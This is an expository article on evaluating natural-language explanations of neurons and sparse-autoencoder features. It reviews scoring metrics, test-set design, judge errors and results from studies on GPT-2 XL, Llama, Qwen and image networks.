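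Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement. The researchers also took neurons whose function they knew, mainly output neurons that each stand for one class, and tested how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and recall 0.67. Cosine similarity did nearly as well as correlation, but adding the same constant to every activation made it almost useless, even though such a constant has no functional importance. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing a check. It is bad only at rejecting descriptions that are too narrow, and most of the wrong descriptions were probably about something else altogether. The researchers point out that hidden neurons may also differ from output neurons.

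Precision and recall are still worth reporting. Each is misleading on its own, but together they are more informative than F1 because they show whether the rule is too broad or too narrow.

### Choosing the test inputs

Randomly chosen text best represents ordinary use, but a neuron rarely fires in it. The neuron in the example would fire about twice in 200 random tokens, so recall would depend on two cases. Researchers therefore usually add text in which the neuron fires. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages that activated it and 100 that didn't.

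On a balanced test of 100 firings and 100 silences, the rule in the example would produce about 90 true positives and five false positives. Its accuracy would be 92.5%, the same as its balanced accuracy on the full text. Its precision would rise from 15% to 95%, but only because the test has as many firings as silences. High detection accuracy on a balanced test is good evidence that the explanation fits the feature better than a guess would, but it doesn't measure how many of the predicted firings in ordinary text would be real. According to Paulo and colleagues, an SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, a rule with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision below 0.2%.

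The correction is simple if one knows how often the neuron fires. In the balanced test, each firing stands for 10 tokens of the full text and each silence for 990. The five false positives then count as 4,950, and precision returns to 15%. However, this estimate depends heavily on chance, since four false positives would give 19% and six would give 13%. Testing a neuron that rarely fires therefore requires far more silences than firings.

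Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used a more efficient version of this correction for images. They mainly showed raters the images likely to affect the correlation most, such as those where the neuron was strongly active and an image-text model, SigLIP, also expected the concept. They then weighted each image to compensate for how likely it was to be selected. This took about a thirtieth as many labels as random selection for a similar error. They estimated that having three people label every image for a single neuron and explanation would cost about $600.

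Many older studies, like Bau and colleagues' check with raters, used only the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. This amounts to measuring recall for strong activations, so it can't penalise a rule that is too broad.

Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of the strongest examples and random text, which became a common choice for language models. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show that adding random text can do little to expose a wrong explanation. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", and the test uses five passages with top activations and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation can get a perfect score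 even though it is wrong about "2001". Correlation passes both sanity checks on ordinary samples, but it failed the extra labels test when Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used this kind of mixture.

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues took ten passages from each tenth of its activation range. This keeps the strongest examples from dominating the score, so a rule that described only those examples would lose points on the others.

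The silent inputs must be chosen just as carefully. Few random passages contain the word "stop", so if they serve as the silent inputs, the rule "active on *stop*" will look almost perfect even for a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Passages with "stop" in other contexts would reveal the mistake. Such near misses are the best way to find where a rule fails, and Bills and colleagues improved some explanations by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then using the neuron's activations to revise the explanations. But a score on near misses is a poor measure of how often the rule fails in ordinary text, because they are chosen to be difficult.

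### Generating inputs from the rule

Existing data may contain few or no inputs that fit a rule, but a generative model can produce some to test whether the neuron fires. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. Precision was the share of these sentences on which the neuron fired. This test would reveal the "2001" mistake, since about half of the generated sentences would contain that year. The precision it gives differs from the precision on ordinary text, because a rare phrase counts as much as a common one. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the explanation covered them.

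For image models, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate a set of pictures from the explanation with a text-to-image model. They record the neuron's activations on these pictures and on a control set of natural images, and then compare the two groups with two measures:

AUC = pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more / all pairs of one generated and one control image

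MAD = (mean activation on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and MAD for mean activation difference. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. MAD has no upper limit and measures how far the activations rise, which AUC does not measure. A few extreme activations can change MAD a lot but have little effect on AUC.

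Kopf and colleagues tested whether the networks responded similarly to generated and natural images. Across 50 classes in each of four networks, the generated images activated the neuron for their class only slightly more than natural ones did. A harder problem is that image generators don't handle abstract descriptions well. If the explanation is "white areas", a low score may mean that the explanation is wrong or that the generated images don't match it.

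The method also favours rules that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron fires on all pets and the rule is "cats". Every generated cat activates the neuron, so the rule scores well, and the test does not count dogs as firings that the rule missed. The control set may even contain cats. Both AUC in this form and MAD fail the missing labels test because they do not count missed firings. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* therefore recommends combining generated inputs with a measure of recall on existing data, as Huang and colleagues did.

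### Comparing a score with a guess and a ceiling

A score means little without knowing what a rule with no information would get. The simplest control is a constant guess. It gets 99% accuracy in the example above, 50% in a balanced detection test, and no correlation at all, because the formula would divide by zero. One of the scores that Bills and colleagues used has this control built in. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give the formula for this ablation score, which in words is

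ablation score = 1 − (change in the model's output with simulated activations / change with the neuron's mean activation)

To compute an ablation score, Bills and colleagues replace the neuron's real activations with the ones simulated from the explanation and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation at every token and compare the two changes. A score of 0 means that the explanation does no better than the average, and a score of 1 means that the simulated activations left the probabilities unchanged. Simulation errors that don't affect the model's output don't lower the score. They mostly used correlation instead because the ablation score takes a lot of compute.

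A stricter control for text is a table of the neuron's average activation on each token, which captures everything that depends only on the current token. An explanation that predicts activations no better than the table, however sensible it sounds, has added nothing about context.

Another control gives the judge an explanation that belongs to a different neuron. Huang and colleagues found an F1 of zero for such random pairs. They also tested whether an explanation could predict the combined activity of several neurons, using a small classifier that they trained for each explanation. With the 16 neurons whose explanations were closest in meaning, F1 was 0.73, which seems good until one sees that 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Most of the success came from training the classifier. A shuffled explanation is an easy rival for a single neuron, though, since it is usually about another topic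 entirely. To test the details of a rule, one would have to swap it with the rule of a similar neuron. (Controls with random networks or random directions ask something else, namely whether an explainable unit is evidence of anything the model has learned.)

Kopf and colleagues estimated how high a correct rule could score by testing output neurons, whose class labels are known. The true labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the network, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. If a concrete description of a hidden neuron scores much lower than the true labels did, the test itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause. The highest possible score must be lower for abstract descriptions, which the generator draws badly.

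Hidden neurons in language models have no such labels. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) instead removes the written explanation from the test. The judge sees five short passages, four of which activate an SAE feature, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. On 105 features, people were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If a judge can spot the odd passage but does badly with the written explanation, the problem is probably the explanation's wording. Failing to spot it is weaker evidence that no rule exists, because four passages may be too few to reveal a complicated pattern.

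### The judge's errors and knowledge

Even a perfect rule gets a bad score if the judge applies it badly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk mislabelled about 13% of images, although the concepts were as clear as "lizard". If a rater with that error rate applied a perfect rule to the 100,000 cases in the example, they would answer "yes" for 870 of the 1,000 firings and 12,870 of the 99,000 silences, so the measured precision would be about 6%.

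A majority vote among raters can be wrong when a concept is rare. If the concept is present in 1% of images and raters err independently, there is only a 6% chance that it is present when two of three raters say "yes", and a 75% chance when all three do. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore calculated these probabilities with Bayes' rule and used them as the labels. This cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about five. In one version, they replaced the flat 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image, so the score depends partly on SigLIP's estimates.

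Huang and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's test sentences by hand and judged more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because the model receives tokens and has no direct access to their letters. The researchers therefore used a program instead of GPT-3.5 for rules about spelling. Otherwise, a correct rule such as "words that begin with *st*" could have failed because of GPT-3.5's errors.

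The choice of judge matters more for some tests than for others. With the same explanations, Paulo and colleagues got higher simulation scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from Llama 70B, but similar detection and fuzzing scores. Smaller judges gave lower detection and fuzzing scores too. Simulation scores from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, even if the studies use the same formula.

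A capable judge can also make an explanation look better than it is. In fuzzing, it might answer correctly without using the explanation because randomly marked tokens look arbitrary. Running the same passages with a shuffled explanation would show how much of the score comes from such clues. This wouldn't detect a judge that infers more from a vague explanation than a person would, and the best check for that is comparison with people. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well explanations fitted particular passages, the rank correlation with the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In the intruder test, where people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, the correlation was 0.83.

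Sometimes there is no correct judgement about whether an input fits an explanation. Huang and colleagues point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, so they had to choose a reading before counting errors. They removed other ambiguous sentences from their tests. Removing these makes the scores more reliable but limits them to inputs on which the explanation makes a clear prediction.

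## How accurate are the predictions on held-out inputs?

The first large test, in 2023, gave mostly low scores. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They used each explanation to simulate the neuron's activations, and scored it by how well the simulated activations correlated with the real ones. According to OpenAI, where the team worked, more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. For a neuron with that score, the simulation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the real activations, even after the best possible rescaling.

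OpenAI described most of the few well-explained neurons as not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many neurons that the researchers did find interesting. OpenAI also warned that high-scoring explanations could do very badly on out-of-distribution text, because they described only a correlation between text and activation, not the mechanism behind it.

The scores were low partly because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. They rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 revised its explanations using counterexamples. The scores also depended on the network being explained. Training models with different activation functions raised the scores, while larger models scored lower, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

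### The best explanations of 2023 under a stricter test

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored 0.8 or more, the top 0.6% of the whole set. They first tested whether each neuron fired on all the inputs that its explanation described and on no others. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56.

The individual errors are often surprising. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words fired on violet and pink but not on magenta. Another, supposedly for the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

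Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing. This made the recall test strict, because GPT-4 wrote the explanations from strong activations but they had to cover faint ones too. The same threshold made the precision test lenient, since even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted as a success. The precision of 0.64 is therefore stronger evidence against the explanations than the recall figure.

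Vague wording probably caused some of the errors. More than 30% of the explanations in the full set contain the phrase "related to", and a description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

Across the 300 explanations in the sample, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and F1 was −0.1, so someone choosing among these top explanations could not have used the scores to find the reliable ones. The scores may still be useful over their full range, because all 300 were between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with F1.

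The second test was an intervention. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model normally continues with "2024". Huang and colleagues ran the model on prompts like this one but replaced the activations of selected neurons with their values from another prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer "2001". They measured the share of swaps that produced the expected answer.

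They used this method on groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations, about 80,000 explanations in total. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming the capital of a country. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well the explanations matched the concept and swapped a growing percentage of them, starting from the top. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons, and with neurons selected for being active on the relevant tokens and inactive on the others.

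On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as the random ones. Only the number neurons did better than random, and they still did far worse than the neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. So some neurons did matter for these tasks, but the explanations were a poor guide to finding them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because choosing neurons by their activations used the test inputs, which GPT-4 had never seen.

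Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems. If a hundred neurons all encode the year, changing one of them will have little effect on the answer, even if its explanation accurately predicts when it fires.

### Descriptions of Llama's neurons in 2024

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 XL. Llama's neurons have gates, so each received two descriptions, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o-mini on successful descriptions and used it to write 25 candidates for each description. They kept the candidate that best predicted the activations on a separate set of text.

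Sampling many explanations helps because a single attempt can easily go wrong. For one neuron in the last layer, an untrained explainer proposed that the neuron responds to mentions of stability and reliability, which scored 0.08. A second explanation, about certain capital letters, scored 0.28, and a third, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The neuron responds to spelling, but the explainer had presumably seen words like "stable" and based the lowest-scoring explanation on their meaning. On average, the best score kept rising as the explainer wrote more candidates, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

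Choi and colleagues compared the explainer's descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons with those of a human expert, one of the authors. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer and could check a description's score and revise it, making about three attempts per neuron. The expert and the explainer each submitted their best description of each neuron, and Choi and colleagues scored these on text that neither had used to write or choose them.

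The scores depended heavily on the model used to judge the descriptions. With a small Llama model that the researchers had trained to simulate activations, the automated descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 and the expert's had 0.55. With a larger Llama model that had only been given instructions, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The automated descriptions scored higher in both cases, but the automated method had 25 attempts and the expert had three.

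The trained judge may be better at applying a description, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it could also have learned links between descriptions and activations that a person wouldn't recognise. It had learned from descriptions written by a similar explainer, which could favour the automated ones. A person using the same descriptions might therefore achieve a correlation lower than 0.61. Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

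Choosing the best of 25 descriptions on one set of text inflated the scores only slightly. On average, they were 0.04 lower on the final text than on the text used for the choice. But the final text was far from ordinary. For each neuron, it consisted of the 20 passages with the strongest activations and only five random ones, so there were few chances to catch a description that was too broad.

Some neurons fired when their descriptions gave no reason to expect it. When Choi and colleagues used the descriptions in a tool for examining the model, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They also found that some neurons important for a particular output had activations too weak for the descriptions to cover. The same collection includes the description that doesn't mention "John" for the neuron that promotes that name.

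### Descriptions written by agents in 2026

The explainers of 2023 and 2024 mostly described a neuron from the inputs that activated it most strongly. More recent systems use AI agents, which can propose a description, test it on the neuron and revise it. In *NeuronScope* (2026), one agent writes broad hypotheses from the neuron's strongest examples. Others break these into simple parts and group the parts by meaning, so that a neuron with several unrelated triggers doesn't get one vague description. A last agent repeatedly rewrites each description using the neuron's activations, to try to raise its precision.

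Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used research agents to study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model released in 2026. Each of its MLP blocks is divided into many groups of neurons, and only a few groups run on any given token. The agents ran experiments on the neurons and described each neuron in ordinary language. A judge model then tried to predict the neuron's behaviour from the description.

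In the detection test, the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify the right subject.

The 95% figure is much weaker evidence about precision in ordinary text, where firings are rare. It doesn't distinguish the judge's missed firings from its false alarms, and even a small rate of false alarms would make most predicted firings wrong in such text.

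Random text is also an easy contrast because it contains few near misses, so even the description "ships" would score well for the Titanic neuron. The model's design may make the contrast even easier. A neuron outputs nothing when its group doesn't run, and this is presumably a common reason for it to be inactive on random text.

Detection against random text can miss a neuron's second function if that function is rare. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode, or role, for tornadoes. They identify a neuron's modes by grouping the circuits it takes part in. If tornadoes accounted for 2% of the passages in which this neuron fires, a description that mentioned only Colorado would lose just one percentage point of accuracy in a balanced test.

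Their evaluation therefore tests not only whether a neuron fires but also mode classification, where the task is to match a firing to the right mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest, so this task matters only for the remaining neurons. For those, it is stricter than detection, because "Colorado" and "tornado" passages both count as firings but involve different circuits.

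In the simulation test, Tigges and colleagues measured success by the effect on the model. They ablated the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated activations in its place. The score is the share of the damage that this repaired:

recovery = (damage after ablation − damage with simulated activations) / (damage that could be restored)

The simulated activations recovered 73%. This is a share of a ceiling and not of all the damage. If ablation raised the model's loss by 10 units and 8 of these could be restored, a recovery of 73% would mean 5.8 units, or 58% of the total. (These numbers are invented.)

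Like the ablation score that Bills and colleagues sometimes used, recovery counts an error only if it affects the model's output. But it can't be compared with the correlations in earlier studies. A simulation could recover 73% of the damage with a correlation well above or below 0.73, depending on where its errors occur.

The 73% also applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues tested simulation above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations and below the 3rd, where they found neurons have most of their influence, which leaves out about 94% of activations. They focused on this range because ablating most of the weak activations makes the model only slightly worse. But the 73% is of little use to someone who wants to know what a neuron does on an arbitrary token.

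The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how well a cruder substitute would do. Replacing every strong activation with the neuron's average strong activation might repair a good part of the damage, because it would at least push the model in the right direction.

In the last test, the judge had to write new text that would activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues report that it could write text on which neurons fired more strongly than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A corpus that large contains many passages on almost any subject, so exceeding its maximum requires a good idea of what raises the activation, not just of the general subject. The result also shows that a description can remain useful beyond the range of the data, at least at the top of the neuron's range, where OpenAI's 2023 warning gave reason for doubt.

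However, one successful passage is enough to set a record activation, while the precision test that Huang and colleagues used counted every failure. A writer who knows only that the Titanic neuron fires on text about the Titanic could get a very high activation by filling a paragraph with icebergs, lifeboats and the ship's name. The description might still be wrong about which of these words matter, or leave out other subjects on which the neuron fires.

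These results describe the strong firings of neurons much better than anything from 2023 did. Tigges and colleagues limit their claim to strong firings because they found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on the activation and the more precisely they can describe it. They also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. The tests used a single open model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the techniques would work on closed models with secret architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

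### Why the scores rose

The correlation of 0.15 from 2023 and the accuracy of 95% from 2026 can't be compared directly to measure progress, because they are on different scales and come from different tests. The table shows the main results alongside the score that uninformed guessing would get. It includes *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an October 2026 study of a model in which only a limited number of neurons can be active at once.

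| Study | Model | Test text | Measure | Result | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 5 strongest passages, 5 random | correlation | 0.15 on average | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, best explanations only | generated sentences, and sentences with firings | F1 | 0.56 | 0 (shuffled explanations) |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20 strongest passages, 5 random | correlation | 0.61 or 0.38, depending on the judge | 0 |
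| *Sparse Transformer* | sparse model | 10 passages with firings, 10 without | accuracy | 87% | 50% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | passages with firings, random text | accuracy | 95% | 50% if balanced |

The explainers have improved. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and by 2024 a much cheaper model with 25 attempts wrote slightly better ones than an expert. Agents that can run experiments should do better still, because they can find out that a description is wrong before anyone scores it.

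Changing the judge can affect the score more than changing the explainer. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, the automated descriptions beat the expert's by 0.06 with one judge and by 0.04 with the other. Switching from the instructed judge to the trained one raised the score of the same automated descriptions of the same neurons by 0.23. The move from simulation to detection, which doesn't require the judge to find the right token, probably also affected the scores.

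Accuracy also depends on the network, though size may not be the reason. *Sparse Transformer* tested 100 random neurons from its sparse model. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to classify 20 held-out passages. Its accuracy was 87%, which was 43% higher than for an ordinary dense model with the same loss. This implies that accuracy for the dense model was about 61%, only 11 points above guessing, compared with 37 for the sparse model. The method was the same for both, so the difference must come from the networks. Some of the sparse model's neurons had quite specific triggers, including loud noises and the moral at the end of a story.

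The evidence on model size is mixed. OpenAI's scores fell as models got larger. Cammarata, who worked on that project and now works at Goodfire, trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. Improvements in architecture made a much greater difference. He could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original model, but with the newer design he could easily interpret at least 99%, with no change in size or training data. These findings are his own judgements of what the neurons mean, not scores on held-out predictions, but they cast doubt on whether size alone makes a model easier to explain.

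The most direct comparison is between two analyses of the same model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of its neurons by their most generous measure. He has since examined 500 random neurons with modern AI tools and now thinks that about 70% have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error on that figure is only about four percentage points either way. The model hasn't changed since 2019, so its size and design can't explain the increase.

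Better tools may explain much of the difference between the 1.7% and Cammarata's more recent estimate of 90% for a Qwen model, but the standard changed too. A neuron can have one main meaning even if its description predicts the activations poorly, as the Titanic neuron would if the judge missed the other voyages and the steam engines. thezvi makes a similar objection in *I Can See Everything*, saying that the two figures are not a like-for-like comparison. To separate the causes, one could have agents describe a random sample of GPT-2 XL's neurons and score the descriptions with the same judge, passages and correlation that Bills and colleagues used. Any improvement over 0.15 would then be due to the descriptions.

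## Do the rules hold for weak activations, rare cases and different data?

Most scores so far come from tests that favour a neuron's strongest activations and use held-out text from the same source as the rule's examples. A rule can do well on these tests and still be wrong about weaker activations, a role the neuron plays only occasionally, or other kinds of text.

### How much weak activations matter

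A rule could safely ignore weak activations if they had no effect on the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured their effect in ResNet-50, an image network. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the network's results changed on 50,000 images:

impact on an image = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

Both changes are fractions of the network's total over all images, and the impact is positive if the neuron improves the prediction. To measure how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most, they summed the absolute impacts on those images and divided by the same sum for all images.

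| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of its effect, all layers | Share of its effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 14% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 39% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 85% |

Some methods base their description on only the 15 strongest images, which account for about a quarter of one percent of the effect. That is almost nine times the 0.03% they would account for if all images mattered equally. Even the strongest 10% of images account for less than a third of the effect.

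The images that activate a neuron most strongly often don't show what causes its weaker activations. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. The rule "snow" therefore gives the wrong prediction for a dog on a lawn, even though a person might connect snow and dogs through dog sleds.

In other neurons, the weaker activations stay close to the main theme. Neuron 140 responds to birds at every activation strength, though the kind of bird varies. Cammarata describes a similar pattern in language models, where a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. In his experience, weaker activations mostly add related things and seldom make a neuron unintelligible. But a rule that mentions only Trump will still miss the weak response to the hats, even if the neuron is easy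 to understand.

### Rules for the whole activation range

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

A weighted sum can explain a neuron by multiplying each concept's weight by the probability that the image contains that concept. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP. For neuron 136, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, so an image that definitely shows a snowmobile and a sled but no skis gets 4.75 from these terms. A concept that activates the neuron only weakly can have a smaller weight, which a yes-or-no formula cannot express.

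The program first fits weights for all the concepts at once on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. It then builds a short rule one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten most heavily weighted unused concepts and adds the one that most improves the fit. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would add too little.

On 10,000 held-out images, the predictions for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, twice the 0.19 of the best older method. In four other image networks, the average ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. The test used ordinary images without oversampling strong activations, so it was harder than most tests on language models. The weighted sums are clearly better than single concepts, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The average ablation score was 0.07,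 little better than always predicting the neuron's mean, and the older methods scored about 0.02 at best.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used the same kind of logical formulas as Mu and Andreas, but split each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the best three-concept formula for each range. One neuron in ResNet-18 responds to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as the activation rises. Another neuron's formulas for different ranges include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park.

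The formulas for the weakest activations had the highest average IoU, 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the strongest. This is misleading because most of these formulas were close to "black OR blue OR grey", which is true of almost any image. The program returned the same kind of formula for untrained networks. If such formulas don't count as specific concepts, 93% of the neurons that La Rosa and colleagues examined had no specific concept in the lowest activation range, compared with 37% in the second-lowest and about zero in the top three.

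La Rosa and colleagues also read the formulas of 128 neurons and judged that about 85% of the neurons responded to unrelated concepts in at least one activation range. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the strongest activations. But La Rosa and colleagues had five formulas per neuron, one for each range, and so had more chances to find unrelated concepts. If each range independently had a 31% chance of combining unrelated concepts, 84% of neurons would have at least one such range. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the lower ranges combine unrelated concepts more often than the top one.

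Five formulas of three concepts each also add up to 15 concepts per neuron, which Oikarinen and Weng consider hard to understand. Their own rules have at most ten concepts, and one calculation covers the whole range of activations.

### Switching off weak activations in a language model

Tigges and colleagues found in 2026 that a language model predicts text almost as well without most of its weak activations. At each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they set to zero the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the active experts (the groups of neurons that the model runs for that token). The model's loss rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2 would rise to about 2.06, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

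An average like this can hide greater damage to particular abilities. One section of the paper covers "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which suggests that the cut had harmed reasoning. These activations, where the gate and up values are both negative, are usually small, so a cut that keeps only the strongest activations tends to remove them.

The result seems to contradict the ResNet-50 study, where the weakest 90% of activations accounted for more than two thirds of the effect. Part of the difference comes from how the two teams added up the effects, and both findings could be true of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 10 inputs and improves the model's result by 1 unit on each. It fires weakly on 990 other inputs, improving half of the results by 0.02 and worsening the other half by 0.02. If we ignore signs, as Oikarinen and Weng did, the weak activations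 account for 19.8 of 29.8 units, or 66% of the effect. But switching off all the weak activations would leave the average loss unchanged, because the improvements and harms cancel out.

The rankings also differ in that Oikarinen and Weng compared one neuron's activations across images, while the 92.2% cut compares neurons with one another at the same token. A neuron whose activations are always small could be at its own maximum and still fall below the cut. In ResNet-50, each neuron's activation was an average over all positions in the image, so an image with a small ski in one corner could count as weak even if the neuron fired strongly there.

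In Qwen, most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3% of its activations, a far greater concentration than in ResNet-50. The differences above may not fully explain this gap, because the networks themselves may differ in how concentrated the influence is. Repeating the 2024 measurement on Qwen's neurons, token by token, would help show how much of the gap is due to the method.

For now, the 2026 result is good evidence that rules for strong activations cover most of what affects this model's average loss, but it doesn't show that those rules are accurate for weak activations.

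### The same test on 23 models

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model and leaves out some of its neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran the test in reverse on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token to stay within that limit.

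In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed was still about 20 times as high.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
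|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The last column is not a fair comparison between families, because those with the largest increases also have the widest range of sizes. Even the lowest share in Gemma 3 is almost three times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. So for dense models, a rule has to be right about more than a small set of extreme activations. The growing number of neurons is a separate difficulty, which matters most when combining the rules to predict the output.

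The 7.8% figure is too low for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a whole. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they left alone a "shared expert" that runs on every token. Including its neurons, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. That implies roughly 500 neurons in the shared expert, which would mean that Tigges and colleagues never tried to remove most of the neurons the model kept. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit, which is still a small share but about one and a half times the original figure.

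In mixture-of-experts models, a component called the router decides which experts run on each token, so an expert's neurons process only some of the text. On that text, the neurons look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore comes from how the tokens are sorted rather than from the neurons themselves.

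The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. But in any mixture-of-experts model, a complete rule would need to include the router's decision. Otherwise, a rule such as "active on text about ships" will predict firings on tokens where the neuron doesn't run.

### Roles that seldom appear

Someone writing a rule may never come across a rare role, such as the tornado role of the Colorado neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe. If the role accounts for one in N of the neuron's firings, the chance that a random sample of n firings contains no example of it is

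(1 − 1/N)ⁿ

| The role accounts for | Chance of seeing it in 20 random firings | Firings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 firings | 88% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 33% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2,995 |

If a role accounts for one in every N of a neuron's firings, a sample needs about 3N firings to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. One example is seldom enough to recognise a role, especially among hundreds of other examples, and a 95% chance of including at least five takes about 9N firings. Held-out tests can also miss rare roles. If a role accounts for one firing in 100, a test with 100 random firings has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

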